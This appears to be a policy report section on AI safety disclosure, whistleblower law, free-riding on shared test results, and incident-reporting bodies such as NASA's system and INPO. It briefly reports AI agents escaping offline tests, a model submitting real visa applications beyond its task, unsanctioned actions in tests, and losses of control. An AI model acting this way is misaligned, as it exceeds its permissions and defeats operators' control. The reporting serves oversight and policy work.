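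The Act's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It does not cover outside evaluation companies or contractors, who do much of the testing of models for dangerous behaviour. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it meets the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not seem to qualify. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who was eligible.

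In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

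The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

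Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company needs rules about confidential material, and well-meaning people can break them. Either way, SB 53's whistleblower provisions might not have helped the three researchers, because the provisions do not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR.

Korbak and Balesni both worked at the point where OpenAI passes information to people who can compare it with what other labs know. According to the letter, the three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI staff must still decide how much to tell an outside evaluator, and some will probably now say less, even if the company had good reason to dismiss all three.

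## Free-riding on other firms' disclosures

A lab may skip a test because the law would make it disclose the result, or because a rival has already run the test and published what it found. Skipping a test for the second reason is a kind of free-riding, which means using what others test or disclose while testing or disclosing less oneself. A mandate can encourage free-riding by assuring each lab that its rivals will keep disclosing their results.

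A disclosure law can help spread results that labs already have but withhold. It can't do much if labs run fewer tests, because there is then less knowledge to pool.

### Testing less

Economists often illustrate free-riding with a simple model, used here with invented numbers. Suppose a lab that can see the results of *E* units of testing in total gains *a* × ln(*E*), and spends *c* on each unit it does itself. The logarithm makes each unit worth less than the one before. An extra unit is worth *a*/*E*, so the lab keeps testing until *a*/*E* = *c*, which gives *E* = *a*/*c*.

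With *a* = $20 million and *c* = $1 million, a lab on its own runs 20 units of tests. Suppose five such labs share all their results. Each still wants to see 20 units, but its rivals' tests now count towards that total. If the labs divide the work equally, each runs 4 units.

| Arrangement | Units each lab runs | Units each lab sees | Gain per lab compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 20 | 20 | – |
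| Full sharing | 4 | 20 | $16 million |
| Full sharing, and each lab must run 20 units | 20 | 100 | $32 million |

With sharing alone, the labs gain the same knowledge from less testing. In the last row, a regulator also requires each lab to test as much as it did before, and every lab gains twice as much as it does from sharing alone. All five should therefore welcome the requirement, although each would gain even more if it were the only lab exempt.

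The result changes when some labs care more about safety than others. Suppose *a* is $20 million for one lab and $10 million for the other four. Without sharing, the careful lab runs 20 units and the others run 10 each. With sharing, the careful lab still runs 20, but the others stop testing because they can already see more results than they would have paid for. The other four know twice as much as before, but total testing falls from 60 units to 20, and the careful lab pays for all of it.

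Real labs would keep testing, because a lab needs to know how its own model behaves before selling it and can't learn that from a rival's results. Free-riding is a bigger threat to work that is expensive and equally useful to everybody, such as designing a test for sabotage or finding out whether a type of safeguard works at all.

### Sharing information about cyberattacks

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied two companies that spend money to prevent breaches and share part of what they learn with each other. In their simplest case, information from the other company replaces a company's own spending dollar for dollar. Suppose each company would spend $10 million without sharing, and each shares half of what it learns. By their formula, each then spends $6.67 million and receives information worth $3.33 million from the other. Both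 spend less and are exactly as secure as before.

Security can also improve. In another of their examples, a company's chance of a breach is

1 / [(*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)]

where *x* is its own spending and *y* is the value of what it receives, which can be in millions of dollars. If a breach costs $100 million, a company on its own spends $9 million and has a 10% chance of a breach. If two such companies each pass on three quarters of what they learn, each spends only $4 million, but the chance falls to 5%. With a different formula, Gordon and colleagues found that security became slightly worse, because the companies cut their spending by more than the shared information could make up for.

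The companies' own costs fall in all these cases, counting both spending and expected losses from breaches. That would be less reassuring for AI, because a lab's savings could come with a higher risk to other people.

Gordon and colleagues also found that when the two companies in their model can each choose how much to share, neither shares anything. If one company shares more, the other spends less on security and so has less to offer in return. Competition doesn't explain this result, because the model leaves it out. Their evidence on real companies was thin but discouraging. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an industry sharing centre.

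A law can solve this problem by making companies share, but they would still spend too little on security, because each ignores the benefit to the other. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each company for its partner's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy. The subsidy would equal the losses its partner could expect if both behaved ideally. Each company would then care about the other's breaches as much as its own. But whoever ran the scheme would need to know the odds and costs of a breach at each company, and nobody can yet estimate these well for a catastrophe caused by AI.

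Throughout their analysis, Gordon and colleagues assume that information from others never makes a company's own efforts more worthwhile. In a footnote, they call the opposite case unrealistic and note that companies would then spend more. Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face breach looks like an example of that case, because knowing what to look for made a search worthwhile. So other labs may test more after news of a failure, while a reassuring result gives them an excuse to test less.

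### Waiting for a rival's results

Clinical trials provide some evidence of free-riding under a real mandate. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that after the 2017 reporting rules took effect, the share of completed phase II trials with results disclosed within 24 months rose from 68% to 78%. For unsuccessful trials it rose from 60% to 75%, so the rules led companies to disclose many failures they would rather have kept quiet.

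But the trials also slowed down after the rule. The median phase II trial went from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half.

Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from their rivals. The comparison over time can't prove this, since trials may have become slower or more expensive for other reasons. The timing of new trials is better evidence. Companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, but only from 2017 onwards, when they could expect those results to appear.

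Waiting is sometimes sensible, since a company that learns of a rival's failure can save its money. Hsu, Lee and colleagues found in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* that drug developers suspended more projects after the original 2007 law, mainly because they learned from peers' failures. While a project is suspended, no patient takes the drug. But an AI lab that waits for a rival's test results can keep training its model and using it internally, so free-riding may delay only the safety check, whereas in drug development it delays the product itself.

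### Disclosing less

A company can also disclose less because outsiders already learn about it from other companies' reports. Admati and Pfleiderer (2000), in *Forcing Firms to Talk*, analysed this with a game between firms. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4*, sets out a version with two companies:

1. Each company's owner wants to sell it. Buyers would value it more than the owner does, so a sale could benefit both sides.
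2. Before learning exactly what the company is worth, the owner chooses how precise its public report will be. Precision costs money.
3. The two companies' values are correlated, so buyers use both reports to judge each company.
4. The owner then learns the company's true value but can't prove it. Buyers worry that only owners of bad companies will accept their price. More precise reports reduce this worry and make a sale more likely.

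Each owner pays the whole cost of its report, but part of the benefit goes to the other. In *Corporate Disclosure*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Pfleiderer explains that companies produce too little information because "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else".

This seems to justify a law that sets a minimum level of disclosure, but Admati and Pfleiderer found that such a law improves welfare only sometimes. A simpler example than theirs shows one reason. Suppose there are two companies, and each unit of information that one discloses about itself also gives investors half a unit about the other. Each company gains 12 × ln(*I*), where *I* is the amount of information investors have about it, and pays 1 for each unit it discloses. Each wants investors to have 12 units about it, so it discloses 8 and gets the other 4 from its peer's disclosure.

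Now suppose a law makes the first company disclose 14 units instead of 8. Investors learn 7 units about the second company from this, so the second company cuts its own disclosure from 8 units to 5. Total disclosure rises by only 3 units, even though the first company discloses 6 more, and investors know no more about the second company than before.

The two companies together are still better off, by about 0.8, because the second saves more than the first loses. But if the first company has twice the disclosure costs and also gains twice as much from informing investors, it starts from the same 8 units and the law leaves the two companies together worse off by about 1.4, because the extra disclosure comes from the company that finds it more expensive.

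In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, a vague report hardly makes a sale more likely, so disclosure may not be worth paying for until it is fairly precise. As Smith explains, both companies may then end up disclosing a lot or both very little, and a high enough required minimum can rule out the worse outcome. A minimum set too low might make companies pay for reports that aren't useful. The "short and plain statement" that California requires after an AI incident could have this problem.

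### Evidence from German companies

Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021), in *When you talk, I remain silent*, tested the theory on private German companies. German law had required limited-liability companies to publish their accounts since the 1980s, but only 5–10% complied. In 2007 Germany began enforcing this rule centrally, with escalating fines and a free online register, and compliance rose above 90%. The rule did not apply to companies whose owners have unlimited liability.

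Breuer and colleagues obtained data from Creditreform, the country's largest corporate credit bureau. After enforcement began, accounts of the regulated companies became 68% more available in its files, while accounts of the unregulated ones became 43% less available. The two groups had followed similar trends until around the time the newly enforced accounts became public, when they diverged sharply, so the reform is a likely cause.

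Creditreform estimates a company's missing figures from those of others in its industry. Once it could download thousands of accounts for free, it had less reason to ask the remaining companies for theirs. So the fall may have happened partly because Creditreform stopped asking, rather than because companies became less willing to answer.

The second comparison measured what companies published. German law classes a company as "medium" if it exceeds two of three limits for two years running. At the time, the limits were €4.84 million in assets, €9.68 million in sales and 50 employees. Medium companies had to publish audited accounts with an income statement and a management report, while small ones had to publish only a condensed, unaudited balance sheet with brief notes.

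Breuer and colleagues estimated what companies near the limits would have published voluntarily by looking at much larger ones, with about €66 million in assets. These larger companies probably had their own reasons to publish more than the law required. They published about 19,000 characters and received about 52 clicks on the register, a measure of how many people were interested in them. That is roughly 365 characters per click. At that rate, a company with 22 clicks would voluntarily publish about 8,000 characters.

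Medium companies just above the limits published about 65% more than this method predicts, and small ones just below the limits published about 35% less. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an elasticity of about −0.5, meaning that when regulated companies disclose 10% more, unregulated ones disclose about 5% less. The credit bureau's figures give a similar elasticity, −0.6.

The two estimates depend on different assumptions, so their agreement is encouraging. The credit-bureau estimate assumes that nothing else made unregulated companies' accounts harder to get after 2007. The other assumes that small companies would voluntarily publish as much per interested reader as large ones do, and Breuer and colleagues found some support for this. They also found, as the theory predicts, a wider gap between small and medium companies in industries where companies tended to do well or badly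 together and in places with more medium-sized peers.

With an elasticity of −0.5, how much of a mandate's effect is lost depends on how much of all disclosure the regulated companies supply. If they supply 80% and increase it by 10%, their reports raise the total by 8%, while cutbacks by everyone else lower it by 1%. The total would shrink only if the regulated companies supplied less than a third of it. Leading AI labs probably supply most of what the public knows about frontier risk, so even if German accounts were a good guide to AI, the labs' extra disclosures should outweigh what others hold back.

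### When one disclosure leads to another

In Kim and Ljungqvist's study, by contrast, listed companies disclosed more after a close rival filed to go public. Both findings can be right, because a rival's report can either answer outsiders' questions about a company or raise new ones. A German supplier's bank could estimate the supplier's finances from similar firms' reports, while investors who read a new competitor's prospectus may start asking how the listed company will respond.

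Companies may also compete for attention. Smith describes a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which investors have time to study only one company's disclosure. A better report from one company draws investors away from the others, so a company that does not want to be ignored has to disclose more. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) shows that, in theory, public information can encourage a manager to volunteer more even without this competition.

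Clinical trials are in some ways more like AI safety tests than company accounts are. *Do firms respond to peer disclosures* (Capkun, Lou and colleagues, 2023) found that drug companies were less likely to disclose a trial's results when peers had disclosed more closely related trials, especially if the companies faced a lot of competition. The effect was weaker when the peers' news was worse, perhaps because a company wants to show that it does not share a rival's problem.

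Pharmaceutical companies could withhold trial results because weak enforcement had made the duty to report effectively voluntary, as Capkun and Wang explain in *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*. Better enforcement would make it harder to free-ride on other firms' disclosures.

How much one AI developer's disclosure reveals about another probably depends heavily on the type of information. If the most capable models can't design a dangerous virus, a customer can reasonably guess that a much weaker one can't either, and has less reason to ask the weaker model's developer for test results. But strong safeguards at one lab are almost no evidence about the safeguards at another. If customers assume that all labs are equally careful, a lab with poor safeguards can benefit from its rivals' good reports without publishing one of its own.

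### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some labs already share information without a law. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what the members' March 2025 agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways to get past a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

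Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or evaluations. This restriction should make a lab more willing to share, because rivals are not supposed to use its information to build more capable models.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Its later issue brief credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

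Those results are promising but hard to judge. Neither publication reports how many items members exchanged or gives an example of a failure that the exchange prevented. They also do not break down contributions by company, so outsiders cannot tell whether one or two labs supply most of the material while the others mainly receive it.

The agreement has at least avoided the complete breakdown that Gordon and colleagues predict. One likely reason is that the same few companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that never contributes can expect less from the others. Another is that a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a company that has already found one can share it with little effort. A promise to run expensive new tests for everyone's benefit would be harder to keep, and the agreement, as the Forum describes it, doesn't include one.

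Its scope also leaves gaps. The grading mistake at OpenAI and Anthropic might count as a weakness that compromises safety, but it resembles none of the Forum's examples. A search that finds nothing does not fit well into any of the three categories, although other labs would learn something from it.

### Would a mandate discourage voluntary sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to a legal duty to report. A lab might reasonably hesitate to tell five competitors about a near miss if doing so started a 72-hour reporting deadline and gave a regulator evidence against it. The Forum has a similar worry about broad duties to report near misses.

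Lawmakers can deal with much of this while keeping the mandate. A law could make the duty to report depend only on the event, so that telling a rival about it never creates a new obligation. It could also bar regulators from using material shared through an exchange as evidence when they seek a penalty, while leaving them free to investigate the event by other means.

The current state laws give the Forum's members little reason to stop sharing, since a newly discovered jailbreak that has hurt nobody would not normally count as a critical safety incident. Members would have more reason to stop under a law that covered all near misses.

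The German evidence gives only limited support to the Forum's warning. The companies that cut back in Germany were those with few or no disclosure duties, whereas the Forum's members are mostly companies that AI disclosure laws aim to regulate. They cannot legally withhold what the law requires them to report, but they could stop volunteering anything more. A mandate would make things worse if it replaced detailed technical exchange between engineers with brief notices to a state office.

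The case for mandatory disclosure is strongest for embarrassing failures, which a lab has the least reason to share voluntarily. The Forum's exchange may work faster than any government office when a new jailbreak threatens every lab.

### Developers outside the rules

Many developers have no binding duty to disclose safety results and don't take part in the Forum's exchange. The three state laws leave out developers below their computing threshold and place the main duties on large companies. Europe's lower threshold covers some of the developers that the state laws miss. A state may also struggle to enforce its rules against a foreign company with no staff or assets in the United States.

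It is often good when small developers free-ride on what large labs publish. A company with twenty employees doesn't have the resources to develop its own test of whether a model will help with biological weapons, so it is better off copying a published one than having none. The large lab loses little, because it needed the test anyway.

A small developer might wrongly assume that another firm's results apply to its own model. For example, it might read that a standard safeguard worked at a large lab and add the same one without checking that it works on its own model. Training methods also improve, so a model below the computing threshold may eventually match an older one above it. Its developer could then offer a dangerous capability without ever having had to test for it.

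Breuer and colleagues point out that rules that cover only some companies impose costs on those companies and benefit their unregulated competitors. In principle, this could shift business towards developers that disclose nothing. Writing a framework and a few reports is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the shift should be small under present laws. It could be larger if a law required expensive tests, or if disclosure helped competitors copy a lab's methods.

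Foreign developers can read public reports as easily as American developers can. This helps if the report explains how to prevent an accident, because an accident abroad can cause harm everywhere. Foreign developers do not receive the Forum's confidential material, and some of it, such as a collection of working jailbreaks, would be risky to send to a company whose security nobody has checked. The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, which would be a useful start. xAI was not among the six companies in the pilot.

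Developers may disclose to protect their reputations even without a legal duty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on areas including risk assessment and information sharing. A bad grade might worry a company that sells to banks or governments, but it will matter less to one whose users mainly want a free model.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and test it without the developer's help. Outsiders therefore depend less on what the developer discloses, and the developer can leave much of the testing to them. But free-riding on those tests is risky because they take place after the release. If researchers then find a dangerous capability, or another lab discloses a flaw in the same kind of safeguard, the developer can fix its next model but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

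## How a central body turns reports into shared knowledge

Even if every lab reported its failures honestly, other labs would learn little until somebody read the reports and passed on what mattered. In other industries a central body does this, either a government agency or an organisation that the industry funds. Suppose a lab reports that one of its agents reached the internet during a test that should have been offline. The body's staff then have six jobs:

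1. They check whether the report is credible, whether they already know about the event and whether anyone is in immediate danger.
2. They ask the lab for missing facts, such as who set up the test and what the agent's instructions were.
3. They record the event in a common format so that they can compare it with others.
4. They look for patterns. A similar report from a second lab would suggest a fault in how people set up these tests.
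5. They warn labs and evaluators that could have the same fault.
6. They find out later whether those labs checked, and what they found.

The "short and plain statement" that California requires may be enough for the first job, but staff would have to ask for more information to do most of the rest.

### Two million reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

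The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA had NASA run it. The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries and described NASA's system as widely considered the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

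Analysts with aviation experience read each report and look for urgent hazards. They can phone the sender to fill in gaps before they remove the identifying details. They code selected reports for a public database and alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard. A monthly newsletter retells instructive cases.

A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

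NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. It also cannot tell from the number of reports how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted host and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since competition discourages them from sharing. Unions also help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

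### Nuclear plants that learn from one another

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached them. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators again cut back the water, and about half the reactor core melted.

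The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every American nuclear operator belongs to it. INPO's analysts screen reports of events at nuclear plants, pick out those that matter to other plants and send recommendations to every plant. Teams that include engineers from other plants inspect each site about every two years and check whether it has acted on the recommendations. INPO also grades the plants, and the operators' chief executives see how their plants compare.

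American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO wasn't solely responsible for the drop, because operators also gained experience and the government tightened its rules after the accident.

Pressure from other companies sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania privately for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

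*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, attributes much of the organization's influence to a shared fear that one more accident anywhere could end the industry. Anthropic expressed a milder version of this fear in its prospectus. But AI labs compete for the same customers, whereas American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and so lost little by helping each other.

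### Automated warnings about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal claims when they share signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious server. The federal agency CISA runs a free service that automatically passes these signs between participants, so one company can block a server soon after another has spotted it.

CISA's indicator-sharing system is the fastest of the three systems and has the worst record. In September 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent agency, reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Participation had also dropped, a major federal contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. An earlier audit had found that the indicators often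 lacked the context people needed to act on them.

Automation could work for sharing new jailbreaks, which a lab can test against its own models as soon as they arrive. It would be much less useful for explaining why an agent escaped from a test, because somebody has to ask what the people involved believed at the time.

The legal protection is also insecure. The 2015 law was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026). Meanwhile, a White House task force was discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Companies will be harder to persuade if their lawyers cannot say whether the protection will last.

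### What nine reporting systems have in common

A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both. Learning depends on candid reports, which people avoid making if they expect punishment. In most of the nine industries they studied, regulators receive the reports that companies must file, while bodies without the power to punish often handle voluntary ones. Regulators may also prefer not to receive reports that could make them look bad.

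Mandatory reporting usually covers serious harm and can produce a lot of information. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's central database, were ones that manufacturers had to file. Mandates can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

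The wording of the threshold matters a lot. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

Near misses are far more common than serious accidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim therefore recommend allowing people to report near misses as well, and they found broad agreement that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

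Reports also have to reach the right place. At least 22 federal agencies have their own rules on reporting cyber incidents, 45 sets in all, which makes the reports hard to combine. In a simpler arrangement, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies at a single contact point and forwards each to the agencies responsible.

People outside AI labs also see AI fail. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers AI agents and openly available models. They point to researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, its victims would know before any frontier developer did.

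### The bodies that receive AI reports

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 gives it no express power to investigate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the attorney general, not the office, seeks penalties. The public can also report incidents to the office, and these reports could include cases that labs missed or left out.

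The office is hiring people who know the subject. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, now works there. But another of the report's writers has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, so the state is competing for a small group of experts with the companies it oversees. *Trust but Verify* identifies how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

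The EU AI Office is better equipped, with more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them worked on matters other than the safety of the largest models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. However, GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require outside investigations of incidents or make developers routinely share the lessons.

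The US government is still building its reporting system. The White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the task force's first action, which followed Anthropic's report that a model had submitted visa applications. In October the task force put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a way for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

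CISA, the agency with the most experience running such an exchange, was not on the task force when Geller (2026) wrote *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. It did help NIST and NSA write the voluntary guidance released later that month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

The guidance covers far more events than the state laws. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

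The visa application incident at Anthropic seems to fit the definition. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one on a government website and submitted it. The grading mistake at OpenAI and Anthropic fits less well, because no agent did anything it shouldn't have.

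The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, depends mostly on labs' cooperation, but it can compare their models directly. When models from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions during its tests, the same people could see both cases. An American state office could see both only if both labs filed reports.

| Body | Power to investigate | How it learns of incidents | Sharing with other labs |
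|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | None expressly in SB 53; the attorney general can subpoena and sue | Mandatory reports, and reports from the public | No set channel |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models | Mandatory reports | No routine duty on developers to share lessons |
| US task force and federal agencies | The task force has no statutory powers | Voluntary reports | Voluntary |
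| UK AISI | Relies on cooperation | Its own tests and what labs tell it | Can publish its findings |

It is too early to judge how well these bodies handle reports. California has not yet published its first summary, and even state legislators may receive redacted reports (CalMatters, 2025).

### Why anonymity is difficult with five labs

NASA can publish a pilot's report without the name because so many pilots could have written it. If each detail in a report ruled out half of the possible senders, it would take about 17 details to identify one pilot among 100,000, but only two or three to identify one lab among five. A summary that mentioned an outside evaluator, a cybersecurity test and an unreleased model might be enough to identify the lab.

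Rivals could also identify the source by elimination. If an agency announces that an unnamed lab lost control of an agent, journalists and customers will ask every lab whether it was the one. The other labs can truthfully deny it, so the source will give itself away by saying nothing. This is the unraveling argument again, and it undermines the agency's promise of confidentiality.

An agency could write a vaguer summary, such as "one developer experienced a failure of containment during an evaluation". That would protect the developer, but an engineer who read it wouldn't know what to check.

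To get around this, an agency could publish the check without describing the accident. For example, it could tell every lab to confirm before each test that the test environment cannot reach an outside server. Labs could do this without knowing which of them had the accident. The same approach would work equally well for the grading mistake.

Other failures need more explanation. A lab checking whether its own models might reason their way to the false conclusion that a real target is fake would want to know how the misbehaving model was trained and what it wrote in its reasoning. INPO's approach, in which members know which plant had the accident but keep the details among themselves, suits such cases better. In AI, this approach would leave out small developers and independent researchers unless the group also published a general version.

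### Near misses and investigations

GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. As a rough estimate, if five labs each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the total in California's complaint against OpenAI, and an analyst spent two days on each, the work would occupy about four people. The usual objection, that trivial reports would swamp the agency, would be right if labs had to report every alert from their monitoring software, so the law would need a definition closer to the one in the federal guidance.

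Near misses would also show sooner whether a safeguard works. Suppose there were one harmful incident and 300 near misses a year, the highest ratio that Wei and Heim cite from health care. If a new safeguard halved both, an agency would need many years to detect the change from harmful incidents alone, but near misses would drop from about 25 a month to about 12. The ratio for AI could be very different, and the agency would have to make sure that labs had not stopped reporting.

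GovAI wants independent investigations of serious events. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, proposes a dedicated agency to conduct them. The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes but does not regulate airlines. Manufacturers and airlines contribute expertise to its investigations, but the board controls the conclusions. Courts cannot admit its reports on the cause of an accident as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue using other evidence.

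Investigators would need strict security because they would see trade secrets and unreleased models. Labs will object to that access, but OpenAI has already let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. A company can limit what invited investigators examine, while a public agency could follow the evidence further. Finding enough qualified investigators may be harder than protecting the secrets.

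Investigators also need evidence, so GovAI would specify what data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Better attribution could have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner in July 2026. Keeping data is just as important, because Anthropic has no record of what its biological-weapons filters would have flagged while they were switched off.

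The accord between the White House and AI companies may bring some outside scrutiny sooner. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. But the accord is not binding, and an auditor that a company hires is less independent than a public investigator.

### Safe harbours

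Hoefer points out that a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer can learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. A safe harbour, which reduces or removes penalties for those who report, makes candid reporting less risky. GovAI suggests trying one, and Kolt and colleagues would combine liability protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Leniency for companies that report their own failures could let careless ones escape punishment. Suppose the fine for a failure is $1 million and the authorities discover one in five unreported cases. A lab that keeps quiet expects to pay $200,000 on average, while a lab that reports pays the full $1 million, so labs have good reason to keep quiet. If reporting cut the fine to slightly under $200,000, a lab would do better to report. It would also expect to pay almost as much for each failure as before, so it would have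 about the same reason to prevent one. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument for rewarding self-reporting in 1994.

Waiving the fine completely would weaken that incentive. NASA's system can be generous because pilots may die from their own mistakes, and it still excludes accidents and deliberate violations. An AI safe harbour should be at least as narrow. It could reduce regulators' fines for promptly reported near misses, but exclude companies that ignored an earlier warning and leave victims free to seek compensation.

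In October 2026 the Trump administration favoured legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The following month, however, its task force urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cyber vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

People disagree about whom this would protect. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes it as relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. The French outlet LeMagIT, in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), presents it as leniency towards AI companies whose models carry out attacks. A hospital that reports a break-in deserves protection more than the lab whose agent broke in, so a safe harbour that covered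 both on the same terms would justify critics' suspicion that it is lenient towards AI companies.

### Passing on lessons and warnings

GovAI's proposal would also require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, have someone check that they fixed it, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. INPO does all of this for nuclear plants. An AI agency could similarly send each lab a warning and require an answer within, say, 30 days, even from labs that found nothing.

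An agency should send warnings before it is certain, label them as provisional and correct them later, because early warnings will sometimes contain mistakes, as Anthropic's first account of its July incidents did. It also has to keep the warnings secure, because a list of faults that labs have not yet fixed would be very useful to an attacker.

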